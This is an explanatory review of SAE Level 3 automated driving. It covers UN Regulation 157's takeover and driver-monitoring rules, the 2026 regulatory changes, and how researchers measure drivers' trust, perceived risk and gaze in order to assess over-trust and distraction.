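# Over-Trust, Perceived Risk and Driver Distraction in SAE Level 3 Automated Cars

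## Level 3 cars and what they still ask of the driver

A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions and lets the person behind the wheel look away from the road. That person must start driving again when the car signals that it cannot continue. A few manufacturers have sold such cars since 2021. Researchers worry that people will come to trust these cars more than they should, underestimate the risk, and become too absorbed in something else to take over well. The rules set out in detail what the driver must still do.

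### Who watches the road and who steps in

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in who watches the road while the automation is running and in who acts as the fallback, meaning who responds when the automation cannot go on.

At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed. The driver must watch the road all the time, even where the system allows hands off the wheel, and is also the fallback. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car does the whole driving task, including watching the road, as long as it stays within the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its makers designed it for (its "operational design domain"). The driver's remaining job is to be the fallback. At Level 4, the car is also the fallback, which is why robotaxis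 can carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

The distinction between Levels 2 and 3 has legal force. UN Regulation 171 (published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database), which governs Level 2 systems, reserves permission to disengage from driving for systems of Level 3 and above, on the grounds that only those systems can manage every situation reasonably expected within their operating conditions. Drivers can find the distinction harder to notice, since a hands-free Level 2 car and a Level 3 car can feel much the same on a motorway. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the world federation of motoring clubs, warns that drivers can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and then pay less attention than they should.

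### A trip under Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the requirements a car must meet before national authorities approve it for Level 3 driving on motorways. It covers "automated lane keeping systems", and its clauses follow the course of a trip closely enough to describe one. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty list.

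The automated driving system is off whenever the engine starts, and only a deliberate action by the driver turns it on. It will activate only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. The car must also have passed its self-check and have no relevant fault, its data recorder must work, and the weather and road must be suitable. The road must bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. If any of these conditions is no longer met during the trip, the car must, with few exceptions, issue a takeover request at once.

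The original text capped the speed at 60 km/h, which in practice limited use to traffic jams. Amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes by themselves while making an emergency stop. The minimum forward detection range also rises with the car's top speed, from 46 metres at 60 km/h to 150 metres at 130 km/h, assuming the car brakes at 5 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 130 km/h needs about 130 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of roughly 20 metres, or half a second of travel.

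A car at 130 km/h covers 150 metres in just over four seconds, and a driver reading a newspaper is unlikely to respond reliably in that time. The United Nations regulation therefore requires the car to handle sudden hazards. It must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. It must avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in too close, and it must brake fully, if necessary, when a collision is imminent. Where the regulation has no specific test, the car must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

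The person comes in when the car is about to leave its operating conditions or has developed a fault. The car's signal to resume driving is the takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", and its timing depends on the cause:

- For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to reach a standstill before that point if nobody responds.
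- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling off a truck, the request must come as soon as the car detects it.
- For a failure that affects the system's ability to meet the rules, the request must come immediately on detection.

Requests to take over are a normal part of using the car. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) lists poor weather, roadworks, tunnels, merges and night-time as examples of situations outside the operating conditions. A commuter could meet several of these in one trip.

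When the car requests that the driver take over, it shows a visual signal, including a picture of hands on a steering wheel, and adds a sound or a vibration. If the driver was watching a film on a built-in screen, the film stops. The car keeps driving and may slow down. Within four seconds the warning must escalate and, unless the car is standing still, include something the driver can feel. The driver can end the request by taking hold of the wheel, but the car must first confirm that the driver is attentive, from a gaze directed at the road ahead or the mirrors, or from a head turned towards the driving task. The driver can also end it by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. The driver must then do all the driving, because the regulation forbids the car from switching automatically to a lesser form of assistance that keeps steering or controlling speed.

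If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop, which the regulation calls a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request began before starting the manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights, aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², and stops in the safest place it can reach, which is its own lane if it cannot change lanes. The system then switches off and stays unavailable until the driver restarts the engine. A car stopped in a live motorway lane could be hit from behind, so the manoeuvre is a last resort and the driver remains the better fallback.

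Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, describe the regulation as giving at least ten seconds for the transfer of control. That holds for ordinary requests, but after a severe failure the car may begin to stop immediately. The ten seconds start at the signal, and the regulation sets no number of seconds between the signal and the event that caused it. It requires only that the request allow "sufficient time" for a safe transition, and the car can't signal an unplanned event before its sensors detect it.

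### What the person may do and must still do

SAE calls the person in a Level 3 car the fallback-ready user. J3016 keeps this role separate from that of the driver, according to Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles*. While the system is on, this person may take their hands off the wheel, feet off the pedals and eyes off the road, and do a non-driving task such as watching a video. The United Nations regulation provides for cars to offer such activities on their own screens. It leaves the question of how drivers may use these systems to national traffic law, so whether they may also pick up a phone depends on the country. The regulation's rule about stopping videos covers only on-board displays, so a video on a handheld phone would keep playing.

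The driver may not get up or unbuckle, and the car issues a takeover request if the driver is out of the seat for more than one second or the seat belt is open. The driver may not sleep either, so the regulation requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, eye closure, a conscious movement of the head or body, or use of the driving controls. Without those signs, the car gives a distinctive warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. Up to 45 seconds can therefore pass between the last sign of availability and the request.

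The car's check on the driver can establish that the person is present and awake, but it is a weak test of how absorbed they are in a film, because someone engrossed in a thriller still blinks and shifts in the seat. The driver has to look towards the road only at the handover itself, so looking away before then breaks no rule. Distraction at Level 3 means being too absorbed to do what the car may still require, and it can therefore develop in a driver who passes every check.

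The fallback-ready user must always respond to a takeover request and to an evident vehicle failure, with or without a request. A failure is "evident" if a person would notice it without watching the road, as a passenger reading a book would notice a burst tyre. The regulation's examples of severe vehicle failures give an idea of what this covers: loss of power, brake failure and a sudden loss of tyre pressure.

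In a silent failure, the car gives no warning. If the sensors miss an object in the lane, the car may behave normally until it is too late, and only someone watching the road would know. A Level 2 driver is responsible for catching such failures, but the rules for Level 3 do not require the fallback-ready user to watch the road, so no one is assigned to catch them. Much of the argument about trust depends on this gap, because a person who trusts the car to warn in time is relying on it in the way the rules encourage.

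### The rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two broader sets of rules for automated driving. One is draft UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale under a 1958 agreement. The other is a global technical regulation for the parties to a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, it will count as adopted after six months, around the end of January 2027.

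The new rules require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the global technical regulation by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes features that need a fallback user from those that do not. A fallback user must resume control on request, and the car must verify that the user is ready before it hands over. If no fallback user is available, or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state. The FIA reports that manufacturers must also clearly explain to users how the system works, how to operate it, what its limits are and what precautions to take. The federation calls this guidance essential because proving that a car can drive does not ensure that an ordinary driver will know how to use it safely.

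In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments to tighten the wording on handovers, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The car would have to signal a handover through more than one sense, escalate its warnings if the user is slow to re-engage, and automatically suspend any non-driving tasks it provides. Regulation 157 already has versions of all three requirements for motorway systems, so the newer and wider rules appear to be less specific than the older ones on these points. Another amendment would change when a user counts as "suitably engaged". Instead of touching the steering wheel, which is weak evidence of attention, the user would have to be physically positioned to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover.

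### Level 3 on the market in late 2026

Hua and colleagues counted three companies that had brought Level 3 to market by August 2025. Honda launched its system in Japan in 2021, Mercedes-Benz in Germany in 2022 and later in two American states, and BMW in Germany in 2024.

On 12 November 2026 the German trade magazine Autohaus reported in *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* that Mercedes-Benz and BMW were dropping Level 3 for the time being, while driver assistance took over more and more tasks. According to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026), BMW has left the system out of its facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand but continues to develop it. Bazilinskyy and colleagues write that manufacturers have also cited costly hardware and narrow operating conditions as reasons for such pauses, and that frequent takeover requests contributed. This is at least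 plausible, because a system that works in motorway jams in good weather and returns control to the driver at the next tunnel is hard to sell at a premium.

China is moving the other way, at least in its rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it published GB 44721:2026, its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, on 30 July 2026. The standard will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the fallback user does not take over, a Level 3 car must bring itself to a minimum-risk state and be able to change lanes to do so. Regulation 157 requires that ability only above 60 km/h. A Chinese delegate told a UN working party in January that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Honda's was the only system in Japan in the 2025 count.

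The United States has no federal regulation specific to automated driving, and much depends on the states. In April 2025 only Mercedes-Benz offered Level 3 there. Its system was available in California and Nevada, for use in heavy motorway traffic at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). If the company's withdrawal extends to the United States, none of the systems on Hua and colleagues' list will be available there. Countries that belong to the 1998 agreement are expected to begin bringing the new global regulation into national law. However, a country may decline if it gives its reasons in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting public comments until 31 July 2027.

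This limits what researchers can learn about Level 3 drivers. Hua and colleagues found that little was known about the real-world safety of these systems even while all three were on sale, and as the market shrinks there will be few experienced owners to study. Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators, and some from hidden-driver studies, in which a concealed person drives a car that the participant believes is automated.

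### The worry as a chain of four claims

These studies bear on a concern made up of four claims. First, using a Level 3 car raises people's trust in it beyond what its abilities warrant, which researchers call over-trust. Second, this trust lowers perceived risk, a person's own sense of how likely and how serious harm is at that moment. Third, people who feel safer look at the road less and become more absorbed in whatever else they are doing. Fourth, when they then need to take over, they do so late or badly, or they miss a failure that came without a warning. Each claim needs its own evidence. Trust might rise with use and still be lower than the car's abilities warrant, or people might look away simply because the car allows it, with no change in how risky the drive feels. The third claim needs particular care because a person who looks away in a Level 3 car is using it as intended, so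 any harm has to show up in the takeover.

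## How trust, perceived risk and attention are measured

Researchers can't directly observe trust, a sense of risk or absorption in a film, so they infer them from what people report, what they do and how their bodies react. Other things affect all of these signals too, and the answers depend on where the study takes place.

### Simulators, test tracks and real roads

A driving simulator consists of a driver's seat, a steering wheel and pedals in front of one or more screens. The equipment can be simple. *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), a study of 26 students in South Korea, used a gaming wheel and a single 40-inch monitor. In a simulator, researchers can show every participant the same broken-down car at the same point in the drive, and can make the automation fail without warning as often as the study requires. They can also have people try a Level 3 car that no company sells.

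On a test track, participants sit in a real car and feel it brake and turn, and researchers can still stage events, such as pulling a soft dummy into the lane. However, a track has little other traffic, and participants know that the staff have planned the events and will probably step in before a crash. Track studies are therefore better for measuring how people take over than how trust develops over months of commuting.

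A hidden-driver study puts participants in real traffic, where a crash could injure them. The concealed person usually drives well, so participants experience smooth, competent automation without the odd errors of a real system. Researchers also can't stage a dangerous failure among other road users. The method depends on participants believing that the car drives itself, since anyone who sees through the trick is rating a human driver.

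Only a production car combines a real system, including its limits, with real consequences. However, researchers have little control over what happens, and serious events are so rare that a study may record none. Because there are so few Level 3 cars, many road studies use Level 2 cars, as Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) did in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*. Findings about gaze in these studies do not carry over easily to Level 3, because looking away is a lapse in a Level 2 car.

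### Giving participants something to lose

The central weakness of simulators is that nobody can be hurt in them. Someone who plays with a tablet while a simulated car approaches a stopped truck risks embarrassment at most. Trust, by definition, involves uncertainty and something at stake. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021), a review of 30 measures, argues that trust is effectively meaningless where nothing bad can happen.

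Testing people in a simulator may not shift every result in the same direction. They might look away from the road more than they would on a motorway because a crash can't hurt them, or less because they know they are in an experiment and expect the researchers to have planned something.

Simulator studies usually use money to give drivers a stake in how they perform. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) had 30 drivers compete in a simulated car that the researchers classed as Level 3, with cash bonuses for the highest scorers. Drivers also searched for a letter Q among Os on a touchscreen and earned one point for each correct search. They lost 15 points for coming within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and 25 for a collision or a last-moment automatic stop.

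Drivers completed roughly 145 searches in a ten-minute session, so a crash lowered their score by about as much as they could gain in under two minutes. The penalty was real enough to make drivers choose between the screen and the road, but it was small, and the scheme rewarded them for looking away. Because only the top scorers won anything, drivers who thought they were behind had a reason to take risks.

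Other researchers have tried to use a story to make the danger feel real. Kohn and colleagues cite experiments that simulated attacks on a convoy and a robot-guided escape from a burning building. Many studies neither use such a story nor tie pay to performance. The Korean students, for example, received a fixed 20,000 won however they drove.

The points and stories used in simulator studies don't reproduce the fear of being injured. Absolute levels measured in a simulator, such as the share of time people look at the road or how risky they say a drive feels, are therefore less trustworthy than comparisons between groups who had the same screens and stakes.

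### Questionnaires and spoken ratings of trust

The most widely used published trust questionnaire is a twelve-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) presented in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. People rate their agreement with statements such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", usually from 1 to 7. To get a single trust score, researchers reverse the answers to the negative statements, so that a 2 for "deceptive" becomes a 6, and then average all twelve. Some report separate scores for trust and distrust instead.

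The scale has known faults. According to an expert review in the HRI Scale Database, *Trust in Automation* (2025), the developers tested single words, but the finished scale consists of full statements. They did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements at that stage. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, examined whether the scale could skew answers. Kohn and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the scale biases answers towards trust, and also cite evidence that it is less sensitive than other measures.

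Researchers also disagree about whether distrust is the low end of trust or a separate attitude. In some analyses, the negatively worded questionnaire items form a separate group, which would suggest two attitudes. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) note in *Trust in automated vehicles* that the grouping could just be an effect of wording, because people tend to answer negative statements differently from positive ones.

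The Korean study instead used a nine-item questionnaire about how well people understand a system and how well they think it performs, partly to avoid words like "deceptive", which imply that a machine has intentions. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most commonly write their own questions, often just one. This makes results hard to compare across studies.

A twelve-item form is too long to fill in during a drive, so researchers usually hand it out before and after. To track trust during the drive, they ask for a single rating, often spoken aloud, such as trust in the car from 0 to 100. They can also ask only whether trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since the last answer. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, measured trust repeatedly in simulated automated driving and found that it dipped after takeovers and malfunctions, then recovered while the car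 drove without errors. A single questionnaire at the end could have missed the dip.

Asking for a spoken rating may prompt a driver who has forgotten about the road to look up and think about safety. A single number also can't distinguish trust that the car will drive safely from trust that it will warn the driver in time, and the second kind matters at least as much for a Level 3 driver.

Researchers cannot identify over-trust from these scales alone, because no point on them corresponds to what the car can do. An average of 5.5 out of 7 might be too much trust in one car and too little in another, so researchers need an independent measure of the car's ability before they can call any rating excessive. Walker, Forster and colleagues observe that researchers more often judge whether trust matches the car's ability than measure it.

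### Ratings of perceived risk

Researchers measure perceived risk by asking people to rate how risky a drive or a moment feels on a numerical scale. Some also build mathematical models that predict this rating from the traffic around the car. Because a single rating combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, a driver might give the same rating to a likely scrape in a traffic jam and an unlikely crash at 130 km/h.

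Risk ratings from a simulator are hard to interpret because some participants may report how they feel in the simulator, where they are safe, while others may report how they imagine they would feel in a real car. Instructions can reduce this confusion, but they can't make participants feel in danger.

Researchers testing whether trust lowers perceived risk need measures of the two that do not overlap. The twelve-item trust scale overlaps with perceived risk because some of its statements concern harmful outcomes. A person who expects harm will score lower on trust for that reason alone, so some of the correlation between trust and perceived risk comes from the questionnaire's wording.

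Researchers have also not settled whether trust in the automation affects perceived risk. Kohn and colleagues organise their review around a model from workplace research, in which perceived risk comes from the situation and influences whether people act on their trust. In their account, how trustworthy people judge the automation to be does not change the risk they perceive. If they are right, a driver could trust the car completely and still find a snowy motorway dangerous. Only studies that measure trust and perceived risk separately, preferably several times in one drive, can test this.

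### Where the driver looks

An eye tracker records where a person's eyes are pointing, and researchers sort the recording into areas such as the road, the dashboard and the tablet. They then calculate several measures:

- The gaze share is the proportion of time spent looking at the road.
- The monitoring frequency is how often the eyes move between the road and something else.
- Glance length is how long the eyes stay on one thing before moving on. The longest glance away from the road is often the most informative.
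- The time to the first glance back runs from a takeover request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the eyes reach the road.

If a driver looks at a tablet for 25 seconds of a 60-second window and at the road for the other 35, the gaze share is 35 ÷ 60, or about 58%. The share is the same whether the driver takes ten 2.5-second glances at the tablet or one 25-second glance. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 90 metres during each short glance and about 900 metres during the long one. A driver who takes the long glance would be far more likely to miss a silent failure.

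The 58% also doesn't measure whether the driver took anything in. A person whose mind is still on the film can look at the road for 35 seconds without noticing that the car ahead is braking. Conversely, someone looking at a tablet may notice brake lights in their peripheral vision, but the tracker will count that time as inattention.

Two gaze measures from the same drive can lead to different conclusions about monitoring. Petersen and colleagues compared drives with and without messages from the car announcing stopped vehicles. With messages, the gaze share fell from 18% to about 12%, a statistically significant difference. The monitoring frequency fell from 0.44 to 0.36 switches per second, which was not significant. If each look at the road counts as two switches, the drivers who heard messages looked up about eleven times a minute, for roughly two-thirds of a second each time.

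The time to the first glance back at the road measures how quickly a person responds once something has happened, so it is a poor indicator of how closely they were following the road before. After a silent failure, researchers have to measure this time from when the hazard becomes visible.

### Skin conductance and heart rate

People sweat more under stress, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. Electrodes on the hand can therefore track stress continuously without interrupting the driver. Researchers expect a driver who trusts the car to be calmer, with lower skin conductance and a slower heartbeat. They also measure heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, which tends to be lower under stress.

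Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, found that people who reported more trust monitored the road less, paid more attention to another task and, as expected, had lower skin conductance. Gaze and skin conductance together predicted reported trust better than either did alone.

Skin conductance also rises with excitement and mental effort, so a thriller or a demanding work email could raise it in a driver who trusts the car completely. Coyne, Ryan and colleagues (2023) set out a plan to review this evidence in *Assessing the physiological effect of non-driving-related task performance in conditionally automated driving*, and expected non-driving tasks to increase bodily arousal. They also cite an earlier review of four studies with 194 participants in total. It found that skin conductance rose and heart rate fell while automation was driving, whereas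 both should have moved in the same direction if they simply measured stress.

Petersen and colleagues found that their messages had no effect on heart rate or heart rate variability. This is weak evidence against these measures because the readings look doubtful. The average heart rate was at least 110 beats a minute, which means about 545 milliseconds or less between beats. But the typical difference between one interval and the next was around 600 milliseconds, longer than the intervals themselves. Sensor noise is a more likely explanation than real variation in the drivers' heartbeats.

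Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart rate variability as the main measure of trust until researchers have validated them further, but are more positive about eye tracking.

### What drivers do with their hands and their time

Researchers can also gauge trust by letting drivers do what they like and recording what they choose. Coyne and colleagues describe a study by Hecht and colleagues in which drivers were free to do other things during an hour of Level 3 driving. Three-quarters used a phone, 60% read and half browsed on a tablet. These choices show how willing people are to become absorbed in other activities, but they also reflect tastes and habits. For example, someone who never reads in cars because it makes them feel sick may still trust the automation.

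More often, researchers assign a standard task and count how much of it people complete. This makes drivers easier to compare, but they no longer choose whether to look away. In the Korean study, researchers told participants to do as well as they could on the task while the car was driving, and measured correct taps per second. A high score could reflect trust, quick fingers or willingness to follow instructions.

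Researchers also count manual interventions, the times a person takes control without being asked to. Frequent interventions suggest distrust, but they can also come from boredom or a wish to overtake. A person who never intervenes may trust the car or not have noticed a problem. Kohn and colleagues add that busy people sometimes leave automation running because they have no attention to spare, whether or not they trust it.

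The timing of a takeover is an equally ambiguous measure of trust. Petersen and colleagues expected trusting drivers to wait longer before steering around a stopped vehicle. Drivers waited 9.9 seconds when the car gave the order "Take control now", and 8.0 seconds when it announced only that a stopped vehicle was ahead, but they rated their trust about the same in both conditions. The researchers interpreted the longer wait as a sign of greater trust, though they acknowledged that the timing may have had little to do with trust for some drivers. Drivers who knew an order was coming also had good reason to wait for it.

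### A study in which the hands and the questionnaires disagreed

*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) directly compared questionnaires with behaviour. The analysis covered 25 drivers in a simulator at Old Dominion University in Virginia, randomly assigned to a Level 2 or a Level 3 group. The simulated car behaved identically for both groups, but the instructions differed. The Level 2 drivers were told to keep their hands on the wheel, a foot over the brake and their attention on the road. The Level 3 drivers were told that the simulation would handle everything, but that they should be ready to take over on request.

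Each driver went through eight near misses at junctions and motorway merges. In half of them, something blocked the view of the other vehicle. An experimenter in a linked simulator drove that vehicle towards a planned collision point, adjusting to the movements of the participant's car. The researchers used video to score the position of the driver's hands at five moments, from 1.5 seconds before the collision alert to half a second after it. A score of 1 meant both hands were resting away from the wheel, and 5 meant at least one hand was at the top of it. They treated higher scores as a sign of lower trust because an earlier study had found that pattern. The drivers also filled in two trust questionnaires, one of them the twelve-item scale, before and after the scenarios.

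| Measure | Level 2 group | Level 3 group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand position (1–5, higher taken as less trust) | 3.60 | 2.45 | Yes (p = 0.007) |
| Twelve-item scale | 3.56 | 3.70 | No |
| Second questionnaire | 6.88 | 8.53 | No (p = 0.19) |

The Level 3 drivers' hand positions suggested that they trusted the car more, but the questionnaires showed no significant difference. Hand position was also unrelated to almost every questionnaire score. The one significant correlation was the opposite of what would be expected, as Level 3 drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher (r = −0.65). Petkac and colleagues conclude that behaviour can capture aspects of trust that questionnaires overlook. They suggest that memory may be part of the reason, since the drivers answered only after all the scenarios.

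A simpler explanation for the difference in hand position is that the researchers told the Level 2 group, but not the Level 3 group, to keep their hands on the wheel. Petkac and colleagues list compliance with instructions among their limitations, but they discuss it for the Level 3 group, who were told to be ready if the system requested a takeover. The instruction to the Level 2 group seems the bigger problem, because it could produce the whole difference even if both groups trusted the car equally.

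The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears, because both questionnaires, like hand position, suggested more trust in the Level 3 group. The gap on the second questionnaire is about half a standard deviation, a moderate difference that a study of 25 people would usually fail to detect. With about a dozen drivers in each group, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 to reach significance, and one surprising result in a series of tests could easily be chance. The study is therefore a good reason not to treat hand position and questionnaire scores as interchangeable, but it is weak evidence that people's actions show trust that their answers don't.

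### Why rated trust and gaze do not always match

The best-known case for using gaze to measure trust comes from a simulator study that Hergeth and colleagues published in 2016. Researchers in other fields had found that people check automation less often when they trust it. Hergeth and colleagues gave 35 participants a visually demanding task during automated driving, so each look at the road took time away from the task. They then compared how often participants looked up with how much trust they reported on what Walker, Forster and colleagues describe as a single-item rating.

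People who reported more trust checked on the automation less often, and increases in trust over the session went with decreases in monitoring. The second finding is more persuasive because it concerns changes within the same person. The first could arise without trust directly affecting gaze if, for example, anxious people both look around more and give lower ratings to everything. Even within one person, growing boredom or practice at the task might lower monitoring while trust happens to rise. Hergeth and colleagues concluded that gaze is a more direct measure of trust than other behaviour, and that with refinement it might allow researchers to infer trust during a drive.

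Other results are less tidy. Kohn and colleagues describe the findings from measures based on the location and pattern of eye movements as inconsistent. Several differences between studies probably contribute:

- **The gaze measure.** Gaze share and monitoring frequency can diverge within a single experiment, as Petersen and colleagues found.
- **The trust measure.** Petkac and colleagues cite evidence that the two questionnaires they used are only weakly related to each other, so gaze can't correlate strongly with both.
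- **The alternative to looking at the road.** With nothing else to do, even a trusting person will watch the road. If a task pays by the point, even a wary person may ignore it.
- **Timing.** Gaze changes from second to second, while a questionnaire at the end of a drive records an overall impression.
- **Sample size.** If the true correlation were −0.4, studies of 25 drivers would get results anywhere from about 0 to −0.7. Some would report a strong relationship and others none.

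Trust is only one of the things that affect where drivers look. A driver may look up because the car brakes, the road is interesting or their neck hurts, so a consistently strong correlation between trust and gaze would be surprising.

Using gaze to measure trust is also partly circular. Researchers turn to gaze because they doubt questionnaires, but the main evidence that gaze reflects trust is that it agrees with questionnaires. A study that infers trust from how little people watch the road also can't test whether trust makes them watch it less, because it already assumes the two are linked. Evidence for that effect has to come from studies that measure trust and gaze separately.

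## Over-trust: what it is and whether use produces it

A driver over-trusts a Level 3 car if they overestimate its ability to drive safely or to warn them in time. Several studies have found that people trust these cars more after using them. Showing that people end up trusting the cars too much is much harder, because that depends on the car's abilities as well as the person's trust, and behaviour that looks like over-trust often has other causes.

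### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action

Lee and See's review *Trust in Automation* (2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. For someone reading in a Level 3 car, the main goal is to arrive unhurt, and they could be harmed if the car fails to do its part.

Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the state of having made oneself vulnerable. Lee and See call it an attitude to keep trust separate from the behavior it can lead to. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Examples of reliance are leaving the system on or watching the road less.

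Trust alone does not determine whether drivers use the automation. An exhausted driver may leave it on despite distrusting it, while someone who trusts it may still drive by hand because the next exit is two minutes away. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026), which describes a simulator study at Purdue University, builds on earlier work by the same team, which found that trust, perceived risk and mental workload can each influence how much people rely on a Level 3 car.

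Lee and See use "misuse" to mean relying on automation in ways that break the assumptions behind it, and "disuse" to mean rejecting automation that could have helped. As examples of misuse, they cite pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and failed to take control even as it crashed the aircraft. They also cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

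Reliance is justified when both the rules and the car's abilities support it. Looking away from the road in a Level 3 car can meet that standard.

### Calibration and a factor of ten

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Lee and See plot trust on the vertical axis of a graph and capability on the horizontal axis. Well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, over-trust above it and distrust below it.

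They add two finer distinctions, resolution and functional specificity. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. If a car copes much worse in low sun on a wet road than on a dry afternoon, a driver who trusts it equally in both conditions has poor resolution. Functional specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and modes or to the machine as a whole. A driver with low specificity might trust the lane keeping because the parking assistant works well.

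In a study of Level 2 cars on the road, Walker and colleagues (2018) describe calibration slightly differently, as a match between drivers' feelings of safety and the vehicle's objective reliability. This definition makes perceived risk part of trust, so researchers who adopt it cannot test whether trust lowers perceived risk.

A driver can greatly underestimate how often a car silently misses hazards, and the error may barely affect a trust rating. Suppose a car meets 10,000 hazards, silently misses ten, and handles or announces the rest, but its driver expects it to miss only one. The driver is wrong by a factor of ten about the failures that matter most. Yet the car handles or announces 99.9% of hazards, and the driver believes the figure is 99.99%. If a seven-point trust scale tracked these percentages exactly, the error would move the driver's answer by about 0.005 of a point.

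The error can also hide inside a low opinion of the car's driving:

| Of 10,000 hazards, the car... | In fact | In the driver's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| handles the hazard itself | 9,900 | 9,800 |
| announces it in time | 90 | 199 |
| misses it without warning | 10 | 1 |

This driver thinks the car needs help twice as often as it does, and might give it a mediocre trust rating. But they still over-trust its warnings, which they depend on when they look down at a book. They expect a warning nearly every time the car needs help, and it gives one only nine times in ten.

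Ordinary use would do little to correct the mistake. If a driver meets 300 hazards in this car, the chance of seeing no silent miss is 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 74%. If the driver's optimistic belief were true, the chance would be 97%. Meeting 300 hazards without a miss is therefore likely in either case. Each driver would have to meet about 3,000 hazards before 95% of drivers had experienced at least one miss.

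This means a driver can have poor grounds for trust without over-trusting. Someone who decides after one afternoon that the car almost never misses anything has very little evidence. But if the car is that good, their trust is well calibrated in Lee and See's sense, because calibration compares trust with the car's capabilities, not with the driver's evidence. The driver was lucky, though, and judging a worse car on so little evidence would lead them to over-trust it.

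### Reading, sleeping and a swerving car

The definition is easier to apply to a person's expectations than to their behaviour. Subject to national law, the rules of a Level 3 system allow a driver to read a novel on a motorway while the car is working within its operating conditions, so reading then is not evidence of over-trust. An observer could not tell whether the driver believes that the car misses ten hazards in 10,000, believes that it misses one, or has never thought about it. Over-trust affects the driver's behaviour only if they would stop reading on learning the true figure.

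Sleeping is different because a sleeping driver can't be relied on to answer a takeover request. This makes it misuse, but whether it also shows over-trust depends on the reason. A driver who dozes off by accident has made no judgement about the car. One who sleeps on purpose may over-trust it, believing that it will always cope or that stopping in a live lane is a safe way to end a trip if it can't. Another may know the danger and sleep anyway, which is recklessness. The same ambiguity affects what people's answers mean when researchers study their willingness to sleep in these cars.

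Suppose a driver keeps watching a video while the car swerves. This is an evident failure, so the driver has to respond even without a warning. A driver who notices the swerving but assumes the car will correct itself is over-trusting it. If the driver is too absorbed in the video to notice, the problem is distraction, and their opinion of the car may be reasonable. Footage of the driver would probably not show which it was, so someone would have to ask the driver what they felt and how they interpreted it.

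Reading in a Level 2 car always breaks the rules. A driver may also do it because they believe the car is still in Level 3 when it has dropped back to Level 2, which researchers call mode confusion. Such a driver could understand what each level can do and be wrong only about which one is on. Better knowledge of the failure rate would not help them, but a clearer display might.

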